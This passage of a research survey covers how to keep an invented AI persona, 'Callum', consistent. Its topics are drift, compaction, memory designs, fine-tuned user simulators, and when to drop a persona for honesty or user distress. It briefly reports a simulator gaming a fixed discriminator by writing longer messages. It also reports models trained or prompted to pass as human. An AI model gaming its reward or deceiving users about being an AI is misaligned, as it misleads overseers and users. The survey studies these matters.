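All these results come from one model in one software setup, and the automated checks ran in quick succession, not over days. The setup may also have made the loss of the persona worse. Only the harness's own instructions remained in the system prompt, and these include an assistant identity, so Claude had another role to take up. If a program's system prompt contained only the Callum persona, losing it would leave the prompt empty, and the experiments don't show how quickly Callum would disappear in that case.

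### What long sessions do to the assistant itself

A model's manner can change even when the harness sends every instruction correctly. *ContextEcho* studied this in 57 real sessions donated by 29 people, most of them software projects done in the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions had between 28 and 2,484 user turns, and 42 were compacted at least once.

At chosen points, the researchers copied the session and asked the model one question in the copy, so the original stayed unchanged. The main set had five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

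To separate the effect of content from that of length, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the average difference:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (F(p) − R(p))

F(p) is the score for question p after the filler, R(p) is the score after the real session, and n is the number of questions. In one case, the model said it had no favourite language after the filler, scoring 3, but chose Python after the real session, scoring 0, so the gap for that question was 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session, across all five questions and 12 points in the session, so its gap was 0.83.

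*ContextEcho* ran this test on 23 models, using a single session of 1,242 turns, and 17 of them shifted by at least 0.30. The models drifted away from the assistant's manner and towards opinions and personal tastes, though most still answered "Who are you?" much as before. Persona drift therefore isn't always a return to the default, which is what happened to the characters in the 100-round study. A drift towards opinions might even be welcome in Callum, who is meant to have views on pasta.

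Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, which seems to contradict this. But they measured models while the models were helping with code, whereas *ContextEcho* asked models to set the code aside and talk about themselves. A model could easily remain an assistant while coding and be chattier when talking about itself.

A small gap also doesn't prove that an assistant is stable. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler, so it was already expressing preferences and had little room to drift further. All 23 models read a session written by Claude, so the other companies' models may have been picking up Claude's manner rather than developing a new one of their own.

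The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of just 0.165, and when five models acted as judge, they disagreed on whether the average was above or below zero. They agreed more on which models drift most. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none, so some newer models still show the effect.

#### The effect of compaction

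If drift came from a build-up of old messages, replacing them with a summary should reduce it. Across the 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 from just before to just after. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.08 of zero as no meaningful change.

Two other results suggest why. The drift was already there at the first of ten checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards, so there was no build-up for compaction to clear. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the model about as much as the real history did. The model seems to respond to the general character of the text, and summarising coding work doesn't change its subject.

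None of these models had an assigned persona, so the result can't show what compaction does to Callum. If the harness leaves his prompt unsummarised, he keeps his job and opinions, but the summary will replace his old texts with prose that isn't in his voice. Leaving his last few dozen texts unsummarised too would preserve examples of how he writes, and they take up very little room at ten words each.

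#### The anchor and its placebos

To restore the assistant's manner, the researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. The first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and a scripted reply accepts this. The next message asks for commands on a single line with no introduction, and a scripted reply gives a command in that format. The researchers insert the exchange once, and it stays in the history.

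On nearly all 23 models, it brought the scores close to the maximum. The researchers then compared it with placebos of the same shape but about something else, using Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions:

| Inserted text | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
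| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

An exchange about converting kilometres to metres produced a third of the anchor's improvement, and the one about numbered lists produced nearly half. Part of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the anchor's content, since any tidy instruction followed by a tidy answer seems to steer the model back to its usual task. The anchor did no better than a placebo on rules about output format.

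The rest of the improvement does depend on the wording, but it is less impressive than it looks. The model is told in the reminder that it has no preferences and is then asked what they are, so it will score well if it simply follows the instruction.

How long the anchor's effect lasts is more relevant to other personas. It was still near the maximum about 100 messages later, while the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. In the student experiment, reinjections lost most of their effect within a reply or two, but the program removed each text after a single reply. An exchange that stays in the history, with a reply already in the right manner, may last longer. For Callum, this would be a stored message such as "you up?" with the answer "barely. what". But the anchor has only been tried on the model's trained default, which is probably easier to bring back than a line cook.

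### Memory that keeps the persona apart from events

Products designed for months of conversation usually can't send the whole history to the model, so they store it externally and look up what seems relevant before each reply. A growing number of designs store the character's description separately so that a summary of events can't overwrite it.

In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a regularly updated persona record on eight fictional characters over 100 turns. Every ten turns, a separate model call rewrote a short record of the character's identity, speaking style, values and recent commitments. The model then replied using this record and the latest turns. A judge rated this method 4.72 out of 5 for staying in character and 4.38 for style, compared with 3.88 and 3.47 for a fixed prompt with the full history.

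The version with the record also leaves out the old turns, so some of the gain may come from removing a long history full of slips out of character. The advantage was also less consistent in games of Werewolf, where seven agents accuse and try to mislead each other. The record kept three of four models closer to their assigned personalities, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ended slightly further from its own.

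A record that a model keeps rewriting can also make a fault permanent. If Callum explains the boiler once, the next update may list him as good with boilers. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PHASE-Tree*, guard against this by letting different facts change at different speeds:

- Name, gender and backstory never change.
- Personality and speaking style change only after evidence from at least 16 episodes, including six highly significant events.
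- A relationship can change after one decisive event.
- Mood starts afresh with each scene.

They built it for characters from series such as *Friends*, where Chandler Bing starts out afraid of commitment and ends up married. A fixed description would leave him still joking about commitment after he married. When a small model wrote characters' next lines in four long series of dialogues, this design came first in 11 of 12 comparisons with simpler versions. The second rule is the useful one for Callum, because one helpful evening would not be enough to change how he texts.

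#### Neutral summaries and characters who know too much

Most memory software records events in neutral language. According to *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), this makes replies generic because the model has to work out again each time what an event means to the character. In the paper's example, a psychologist character who reads a neutral note about late-night gaming can offer only "you should rest more". The paper's system, DualMem, stores both the fact and the character's own interpretation of it, in this case behavioural fatigue, linked together.

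On a test of whether the system had stored and found the right interpretations, DualMem scored 0.73, while the best of eight ordinary memory systems scored 0.41. On plain facts the scores were nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.74. DualMem had trained on material from the same dataset and most of the other systems had not, which probably explains part of its lead. Still, a summary prompt can easily copy the idea by asking for Callum's view of events, so that the summary includes "landlord's ignoring us again" instead of the neutral "The landlord has not replied since Monday".

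Looking up more facts can also make a model worse at playing a character. For *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,386 questions about characters from eight novels. The character could know the answers to some of them at that point in the story, and should decline to answer the rest.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No lookup | 36.4% | 38.2% |
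| Ordinary lookup in the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| Lookup limited to what the character knows | 68.1% | 81.2% |

Ordinary lookup made the characters better informed but much worse at refusing questions they shouldn't be able to answer. The same unlimited knowledge reveals the assistant behind a persona. The third method labels each fact with the characters who could have learned it. When the researchers kept the facts but ignored the labels, correct refusals fell to 49.8%. Callum would have the same problem with a shared store of household information that included the boiler manual.

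#### Having a memory and using it

All the designs above assume that the model will act on what the program gives it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that this assumption fails in long sessions and that a program should check behaviour as well as supply memories. The best measurement is in *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which sets up 310 situations where a good reply depends on shared history that nobody mentions, such as the user's earlier request for distance.

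Given exactly the right memories, the model used them properly in 50.7% of cases. MindMem, the paper's own system, reached 59.0%, while the best of the other memory systems reached 34.8%. MindMem keeps separate notes on the character, the user and their relationship. Before each reply, a small model reads the notes, picks out what matters and writes down what the user probably needs. That interpretation may be why MindMem beat a prompt with the correct memories but no guidance. On direct questions about the facts, MindMem got 82.6% right, so it often failed to use a memory it had.

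Smaller changes bring smaller gains. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses no outside store and only rearranges the prompt, putting core traits first and then the character's behaviour in particular situations, each with cues for when it applies. This raised Qwen3-8B's score from 7.95 to 8.12 out of 10. In *Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a platform for simulating older adults, the roles were told apart with 83.3% accuracy at first. Adding a database of past conversations raised this to 88.9%, and adding a model of each person's beliefs and coping habits raised it to 94.4%. It seems worth storing a character's beliefs as well as what has happened to them.

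### Testing a restart and a summary

Someone who runs Callum can test both events in an afternoon:

1. Record the complete request on the first turn, after a restart and after a compaction. Check that the persona is in all three, word for word. This step alone would have found the fault in Paul's harness.
2. Prepare two histories, one full of Callum's talk and one that ends in requests or automated messages. The first kind can hide a missing prompt, as it did for Paul.
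3. Make four versions of each: uninterrupted, restarted, compacted, and one with the persona deliberately left out. If the last version passes, the questions are too easy.
4. Put each question in a separate call on a copy of the conversation, as *SPASM* does.
5. Repeat each question and compare the failure rates with those of the uninterrupted version.

These constructed questions cover the main things Callum could lose:

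| Message | What it tests | A reply in character |
|---|---|---|
| "who's this?" | Who is speaking, without supplying the name | "callum. new phone?" |
| "how do i bleed a radiator" | The limits set in the prompt | "no idea. ask the landlord" |
| "when's the landlord coming again?" | An event from the old messages | "thursday. apparently" |
| "back late, don't wait up" | His manner when nothing calls for it | "wasn't going to" |

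A few good answers are weak evidence that the persona holds. If 20 independent attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. It takes about 60 clean attempts to bring that limit below 5%. The test also needs repeating after every update to the harness, since an update can change what the harness sends to the model even when the stored conversation stays the same.

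## Training a model to speak as someone else

When Paul's harness stopped sending his persona, the model spoke as Claude, its default character from post-training. A prompt can't change that default, but fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can make the model fall back to writing like a customer or a flatmate instead of an assistant.

Most of the trained models below still need a prompt that specifies the persona's identity or goals. Training changes how they fill in what the prompt leaves out.

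### What a prompt leaves in place

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two small chat models answer questions from Reddit and StackExchange, and trained a classifier to tell their answers from people's. The classifier scored above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system prompt describing an ordinary user of the site made the answers shorter and somewhat harder to spot. Fine-tuning on human-written answers helped much more. It also restored more of the variety among different people's answers to the same question, and the improvement carried over to the site the model hadn't trained on.

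Their explanation starts from preference training, which favours the replies people like over the replies people give. Suppose that people give reply y with probability p(y), that training rewards it by r(y), and that the model starts out answering exactly as people do. The training then aims for

q(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A constructed example with β = 1 shows what this does to replies to "boiler's gone again":

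| Reply | How often flatmates give it | Reward | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ugh" | 50% | 0 | 18% |
| "ring the landlord" | 30% | 1 | 29% |
| A full explanation | 20% | 2 | 53% |

People wrote all three replies and set the rewards, yet the trained model explains boilers more than twice as often as flatmates do. In the experiments, any uneven weighting made the models fit human answers less well, even when the researchers shuffled the weights at random. Weighting human replies equally therefore gives a different result from rewarding the best ones. However, the experiments tested only single answers and compared them with a crowd's answers rather than one person's.

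### Learning the human's turns

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat with the roles reversed, so the model read the conversation so far and learned to predict what the person would write next. A conversation with five user messages gave six training examples, one for each message and one for the ending, where the correct output is a special marker that stops the conversation. About 344,000 conversations produced just over a million examples.

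A simulator also needs a goal to direct it towards a task, but if the goal contains every detail, the model just repeats it. Naous and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o summarise each user's goal in general terms, and put that summary, called the intent, at the start of each training example. Someone who uses UserLM-8b writes an intent and leaves the wording to the model.

| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o, prompted | People |
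|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in opening messages | 94.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent | 2.7% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Likelihood of human authorship, from an AI detector | 80.2% | 3.3% | 90.2% |
| Stays in the user's role | 94.0% | 38.9% | |
| Keeps to its goal when the assistant suggests another | 94.7% | 71.0% | |
| Ends the conversation at the right point (F1, 0 to 100) | 63.5 | 1.4 | |

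The F1 score in the last row rises when a model ends conversations where the real user did and falls when it ends them elsewhere. GPT-4o was prompted to stop once it had what it wanted, but it still hardly ever stopped where the real user had. Telling a chat model to end a conversation is apparently not enough to overcome its tendency to prolong it.

The assistant scored much lower when UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but some of the drop may be due to flaws in the simulator. UserLM-8b passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and it added its own requirements, such as a particular name for a function, far more often (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users do these things too, but the test didn't measure how often because it included no real users.

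UserLM-8b also learned only from people talking to a chatbot, who mostly want help with a task. So if it played the tired flatmate Callum, it might well ask the other flatmate for that kind of help, such as writing a cover letter.

### Sounding human and staying on task

A successor, UserLM-2.0, tries to keep the human manner and add control. In Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, the researchers first repeated the role-reversed training and then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, a program scores the attempt and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the model wrote its side of a whole conversation, and the reward was:

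quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model repeats itself, copies the intent or switches to the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. A 0 cancels everything else. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the model conveys. Termination adds 0.2 if the model ends the conversation once it has said everything and subtracts 0.2 if it leaves early.

The simulator learns to sound natural from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps because the simulator soon learned to fool a fixed one by writing longer messages in fewer turns.

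They then counted a conversation as valid if it met the quality standard, ended properly, conveyed at least 80% of the task and fooled at least one of three detectors:

| Simulator | Share of the task conveyed | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

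GPT-5.6-Sol is a 2026 model, so the weakness of prompted simulators is not limited to old models. But fooling one detector out of three is a lenient test. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave that model's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before the reinforcement learning. The rewards made the simulator much better at its task but also made its style easier to recognise.

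A poor reward for sounding human can be worse than none. The simulator fooled a detector in 42.0% of conversations without such a reward, in 14.0% or 24.5% when an LLM judge supplied it, depending on how the judge scored, and in 11.3% when a fixed discriminator did. Training Callum with a chat model as the judge of whether he sounds human will probably cause similar trouble.

The training conversations had at most five user messages. When it had seven requirements to convey, UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations only 12.6% of the time, though every earlier simulator was below 1%.

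Chat logs also leave out why people wrote what they did. *MIMESIS* (2026) tries to add those reasons by training user simulators on conversations together with the users' own explanations for each message. This could suit a character like Callum, who keeps his texts short because he wants to go to bed.

### How far better prompting gets

In Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the measure of a simulator is the assistant it helps to train. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, each with a different simulated user, and compared them with the original on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real chatbot users. All the simulators in this comparison used the same 14B chat model:

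| Simulated user | How often its assistant beat the original |
|---|---|
| Prompted with a goal and told to play a human user | 55.4% |
| Prompted, but with a real person's opening message | 59.9% |
| Prompted with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The better prompts closed nearly half of the gap between the simplest prompt and fine-tuning. Switching to a larger, newer 32B model did not significantly improve the prompted simulator, which reached 63.3% with the best prompt. Fine-tuned simulators improved with size, from 67.9% at 7B to 75.0% at 32B.

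In a further test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the one trained with the simplest prompted user to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The test left out the two better prompts, so it compares fine-tuning only with the weakest prompt.

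The simulated conversations lasted at most five turns. The results also measure how useful a simulated user is for training, which is only loosely related to how well it plays a character. On WildBench, the advantage of fine-tuning was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics and coding, so a realistic partner seems to matter most when a task has no single correct answer.

### Rewarding a consistent character

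In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay in character as one particular person over a long conversation, which none of the simulators above had to do. They trained it in three roles: a chat partner with a life story, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient in therapy. Models that are only prompted to play the patient tend to act as if they have recovered after a few kind words.

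They measured consistency in three ways, each with an LLM judge:

- Prompt-to-line consistency compares every line with the persona's description.
- Line-to-line consistency checks whether a line contradicts anything the character said earlier.
- Question-and-answer consistency puts multiple-choice questions about the persona to the model during the conversation.

The first of these served as the reward. With P for the description, r(t) for the character's line number t and T for the number of lines, the score is:

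C = (1/T) · Σ J(P, r(t))

J is 1 if the judge finds that the line fits the description and 0 if not. The second measure would have been a poor choice, because a character who has drifted from the description can still be consistent with their own earlier drifted lines. In one conversation, Deborah from West Virginia ended up repeating her partner's praise of the parks around Duluth almost word for word, so each repetition matched her previous one even though it contradicted her description.

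The abstract reports that training reduced inconsistency by over 55%, but the results show the consistency score rising by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. These are probably proportional increases, because adding 20.6 percentage points to the student's original score of 0.82 would exceed the maximum of 1. If so, the patient's score rose from about 0.66 to 0.90, so inconsistent lines fell from about 34% to 10%, a reduction of about 72%.

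Prompting alone can achieve part of this gain. With only a prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.97 as the chat partner but 0.64 as the patient. Qwen3 32B scored 0.46 as the patient. Training therefore seems most worthwhile for characters whose behaviour conflicts with the assistant's, such as someone who stays depressed while a kind person tries to help.

The reward can penalise realistic lines because the judge read each one without the rest of the conversation. In a sample session, Alex, who has impostor syndrome, described living "on borrowed time" and fearing that one wrong move would bring everything down. The judge marked this as inconsistent, although the fear fits the condition well. It accepted a later line about having just been lucky, which comes almost directly from Alex's persona description. A model trained on such scores may learn to restate its description. Abdulhai and colleagues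 also warn that their method may penalise justified changes of mind.

The trained models kept a high score throughout test conversations of 10 to 60 lines, with up to 30 from each side. This is the longest test of a trained persona described here, but the 100-round conversations in which prompted characters faded were more than three times as long.

### Turning human traits into a reward

HAL, short for Human Aligning LLMs, rewards a general human manner instead of a particular description. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, took their data from the Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed with a persona prompt, as reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The method has four steps:

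1. GPT-5 read 557 pairs of chats, guessed which witness was human and gave its reasons. It was right 64.8% of the time.
2. Grouping 2,735 such reasons produced 32 traits, of which the researchers kept the 16 most informative.
3. GPT-5 rated each chat from 1 to 5 on every trait. A statistical model then gave each trait a weight according to how well it separated people from machines. A chat's score is the sum of its ratings times their weights, plus a constant.
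4. Several models wrote dialogues for 1,800 invented patients. Pairs with clearly different scores became training data, with the higher-scoring dialogue as the preferred one.

Some of the weights are surprising:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies without over-explaining | +1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 |
| Lowercase texting | +0.47 |
| Occasional impatience, ending the chat quickly | +0.26 |
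| Natural follow-up questions that move the chat on | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

GPT-5 had listed natural follow-up questions as a sign of a human, but HAL gives them a negative weight. Among chats with the same ratings on the other traits, those with more follow-up questions were more likely to come from a machine. HAL therefore rewards a model for asking fewer of them, other things being equal. This suits Callum, but it could harm a companion or an interviewer, whose role includes asking questions. The weights also depend on one another and on this set of short, informal chats, so they are not a general guide to sounding human.

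In the final test, 69 people played doctors and compared pairs of chatbots that played patients. Qwen2.5 14B with HAL training won 61.8% of its comparisons, the same model without it won 53.6%, and GPT-4o mini won 34.3%. Participants could decide after as few as two turns with each chatbot, so the result shows that HAL improves a first impression but not whether the chatbot keeps up its manner in a longer conversation.

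*Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports larger margins. Raters judged the fine-tuned models more human-like than the official chat versions 79.6% to 89.6% of the time. But they compared only single responses, and those from the official versions were often recognizable as AI because of disclaimers such as "I am just a language model".

### Using a model that was never an assistant

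A base model has had no post-training, so it has no default assistant behavior to suppress. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions. Each model read part of a real conversation and wrote the person's next message eight times.

MAUVE measures how closely the whole range of a model's messages matches the range of people's, with 1 meaning they are indistinguishable. The larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit threads and chatbot logs, well above their chat versions. The base models' eight attempts also differed more from one another than the chat versions' did.

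The chat versions reveal too much at once. In one example, the speaker was planning a trip and had a private list of wishes, such as outdoor seating. When the other side asked "Hi, how are you doing today?", the person and the base model both said they were fine and thanked them. The chat version immediately asked for recommendations with outdoor seating. Chat versions expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message on average, while people expressed 0.9.

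A base model is harder to control because it continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so "you never give advice" may have little effect. To make it speak as Callum, someone would have to write a document in which he is the likely next speaker, such as a long first-person account of his week or a page of his texts. A short list of traits fits many people, and the model may speak as a different one each time.

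According to Kang and colleagues, base models also sometimes give replies that suit a different kind of conversation, drift from the speaker's goal over a long text, and produce harmful content more readily. Like chat models, they also use knowledge the persona wouldn't have, so Callum might still explain the pressure gauge.

The proposed remedy is a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and a chat model chooses one but may not rewrite it. The tandem's text was almost as close to human text as the base model's, and its order of conversational moves was more human. On a scale where 0 means identical to people, three-move sequences scored 0.28 with the tandem and about 0.33 with the larger base models alone. For Callum, the chat model could reject any candidate that contains boiler advice.

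Other evidence also favours base models, but less strongly. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) found that base models were the hardest to distinguish from people, but a classifier still told them apart 75% to 85% of the time. Fine-tuning made some of them easier to detect. Naous and colleagues, by contrast, improved base models by fine-tuning them on user messages, and got a better fit than when they started from chat models. The data and the training method evidently matter as much as whether the model is fine-tuned.

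### Choosing an approach

All these methods need a model whose weights the builder can download, so they rule out most of the strongest chat models. They differ in what else they need:

| Approach | Data | Reported computing time | Fit to one character | Length tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed roles (UserLM-8b) | 344,000 real conversations | 227 hours on four processors | An average user with a goal | About 2 to 7 turns |
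| Reward for consistency | Persona descriptions, simulated dialogues and a judge | 2 to 3 days to make the data, then about 10 hours of training | Follows the description it receives | Up to 60 lines |
| HAL | Turing-test chats and a judge | 48.5 processor-hours for seven models | The same traits for everyone | Two turns or more |
| Base model | Samples of the character's writing | No training | Depends on the samples | The next message only |

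Training data is often a bigger problem than computing time, because nobody has 344,000 texts written by a particular persona, such as a tired line cook. Once trained, a simulator can save money, because a small model is cheap to run. Gul and colleagues estimate that 100 valid conversations cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0 and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol.

Training, like steering, has trouble fitting an individual, because a model trained on many people's messages learns their average habits. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding a simulator when an LLM judge with access to a user's earlier messages can't tell the simulator's reply from the user's own. This method beat the others tested in both chat and Reddit discussions. The result seems to conflict with the poor results that Gul and colleagues got from LLM judges, but the judge's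 access to one person's history may explain the difference. The method suits a real person with a long record of messages better than it suits Callum, who has only the texts that someone invents for him.

None of these studies ran a trained persona for a hundred rounds, so it is unknown whether training prevents the persona from fading or only changes what replaces it. A UserLM that stopped following its persona would presumably write more like the average ChatGPT user.

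A prompt with a check on each reply is still the sensible way to start with a single invented character. If Callum has to run on an open model for months, the replies that passed the check could be used to train it, preferably after a person has rewritten the ones that sound wrong. Training on them with equal weight seems safer than rewarding the most Callum-like texts, because favouring some replies over others made models less like people in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. No study here has tried this on an invented character.

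## When a persona has to be dropped

A persona that never slips is ideal for a user simulator that only talks to other models. But the flatmate texting Callum may be a real person, who might sincerely ask whether Callum exists or say they can't go on. Callum's prompt covers neither case, and it would make his answer worse by having him keep his texts short, end on a complaint and want to go to bed.

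### What the companies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a builder give the model another name and character, but they set different limits on misleading the user.

OpenAI's 2025 rules made honesty a default that a developer could explicitly override. In one example, a developer called the model Fred and told it to deflect if users asked whether it was based on GPT-4. The approved answer, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred", hid the underlying model but still told users they were talking to a bot. OpenAI also warned developers that using a model's output to mislead people might break its usage policies. The rules had no example of a developer ordering the model to say it was human, so it was unclear whether they allowed such an order.

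The October 2026 revision lists honesty and transparency among five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, so developers probably still have much of this latitude. Under the revision, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation. If Callum could send email, the model should treat a rude message to a real landlord as a real action, even in character.

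Anthropic is stricter about users who sincerely ask whether they are talking to an AI. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage that tells Claude to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona. Most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies on judgment instead of fixed rules, so Claude should answer truthfully even if the persona prompt doesn't mention the question. But Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and concedes that Claude may not always live up to it, so a builder still has good reason to include the rule in the prompt.

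How Anthropic's rule applies depends largely on what counts as asking "sincerely". If a detective in a user's story asks a suspect whether he is human, the user is not asking the model. OpenAI's 2025 rules made a similar exception for invented statistics in a satirical article, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The Turing test is harder to classify because its judges want to know which witness is the machine but have agreed to be misled for a few minutes. Read literally, Anthropic's rule would end the test at the first direct question.

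### A user in distress

OpenAI and Anthropic both want the model to stay with a user who may be in danger. OpenAI's 2025 rules said the model should never change the subject or quit in a conversation about mental health. Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, but *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Claude won't use it if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Callum's "nah asleep in ten mins" is a good text on most nights, but it would be a very bad one on this night because it pulls away from a user who may be in danger.

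Grim material alone is not a reason to drop a persona. Anthropic's ban on sustained cruelty towards Claude, in force since 12 November 2026, exempts "dark creative themes". Distress is a reason only if it is the user's own. A trainee doctor may need to practise with a simulated patient who talks about suicide, and the exercise would be useless if the model dropped the persona at that point.

In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user says that newscasters on television can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, the model gently suggests other explanations. If the user adds that it is stressing them out, the model suggests a clinician or someone they trust and gives crisis numbers. Dropping the persona and reciting a disclaimer is not enough. For a user who may be suicidal, OpenAI rejected the reply "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", even though a crisis line followed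 it, and approved a reply that started with sympathy.

Some limits apply even when there is no crisis. A 2025 rule that developers could not override bars a model from drawing the user into a relationship that undermines their wish for human company. A companion persona can be affectionate, but it can't agree that the user's friends are not worth the trouble. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17.

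A builder can't count on the model to notice unaided when it should drop the persona. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations already move models away from the assistant's usual behaviour, so the model may be especially unreliable in the conversations where the user most needs it to step out of the persona.

### Laws on disclosure and long sessions

Three laws bear directly on a companion such as Callum. The table gives their main terms as enacted:

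| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Systems covered | AI companions that simulate a lasting relationship | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | AI systems that interact directly with people |
| First disclosure | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | If a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, and always for users known to be minors | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
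| Reminders | At least every three hours, for all users | At least every three hours, for users known to be minors, with a suggestion to take a break | None |
| Suicidal users | The operator needs a protocol that refers them to crisis services | The same, and the operator must publish it | Not covered by this article |

Going by these dates, all three apply in December 2026, but they cover different people. An adult in New York who texts Callum continuously from seven until eleven should get a notice at seven and another by ten. In California, a 15-year-old would get a timed reminder if the operator knows their age, but an adult would not. In the EU, one clear notice at the start is enough.

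New York defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, remembers earlier conversations and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. Callum might fall outside this definition because he almost never asks how anyone feels. Relying on this would be risky, since his prompt still allows an occasional "you?" and a court could read the definition more broadly.

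California exempts customer-service bots and video game characters that can only talk about the game. A simulated customer that tests another bot has no human user to inform under any of these laws.

The operator has to give these notices, but the character doesn't have to speak them, and it is better for the app to display them. A chat model has no clock, so it can't track when three hours have passed unless the program supplies the time. A notice written as one of Callum's texts also becomes part of the conversation history, which gives the model an example of Callum speaking as an AI.

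### Do reminders help?

The main reason for disclosure is that people act differently when they know they are talking to a program. In a 2019 field experiment, Luo and colleagues had chatbots make sales calls to a financial company's customers. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a bot cut purchases by almost 80%. Those customers evidently cared who was calling, and a company that hides this takes a decision away from them. Disclosure also makes it easier to leave a harmful exchange, because it is easier to stop answering a program than a friend who seems to need you.

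Disclosing that a persona is an AI can make its messages less comforting. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by people, but that recipients felt less heard once they learned an AI was the author.

Both experiments tested a single disclosure, but the laws in New York and California require repeated reminders, mostly to people who chose a chatbot and already know what it is. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, argue that such reminders may do little for these users and could make an isolated person feel more alone. They base this on related research and did not test the reminders themselves. A trial would need to randomly assign users of companion chatbots to different reminder intervals and record their distress as well as their time spent chatting.

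Reminders that the persona is an AI can also spoil activities that people have agreed to. A reader of interactive fiction doesn't need to be told every few pages that a character is software, and neither does a student nurse practising with a simulated patient. In research, a reminder halfway through can change the behaviour under study. Consent given at the start covers these cases fairly well, as long as the person can withdraw it at any time. It works less well for companion personas, because someone who agreed to a bit of fun may depend on the companion a few months later.

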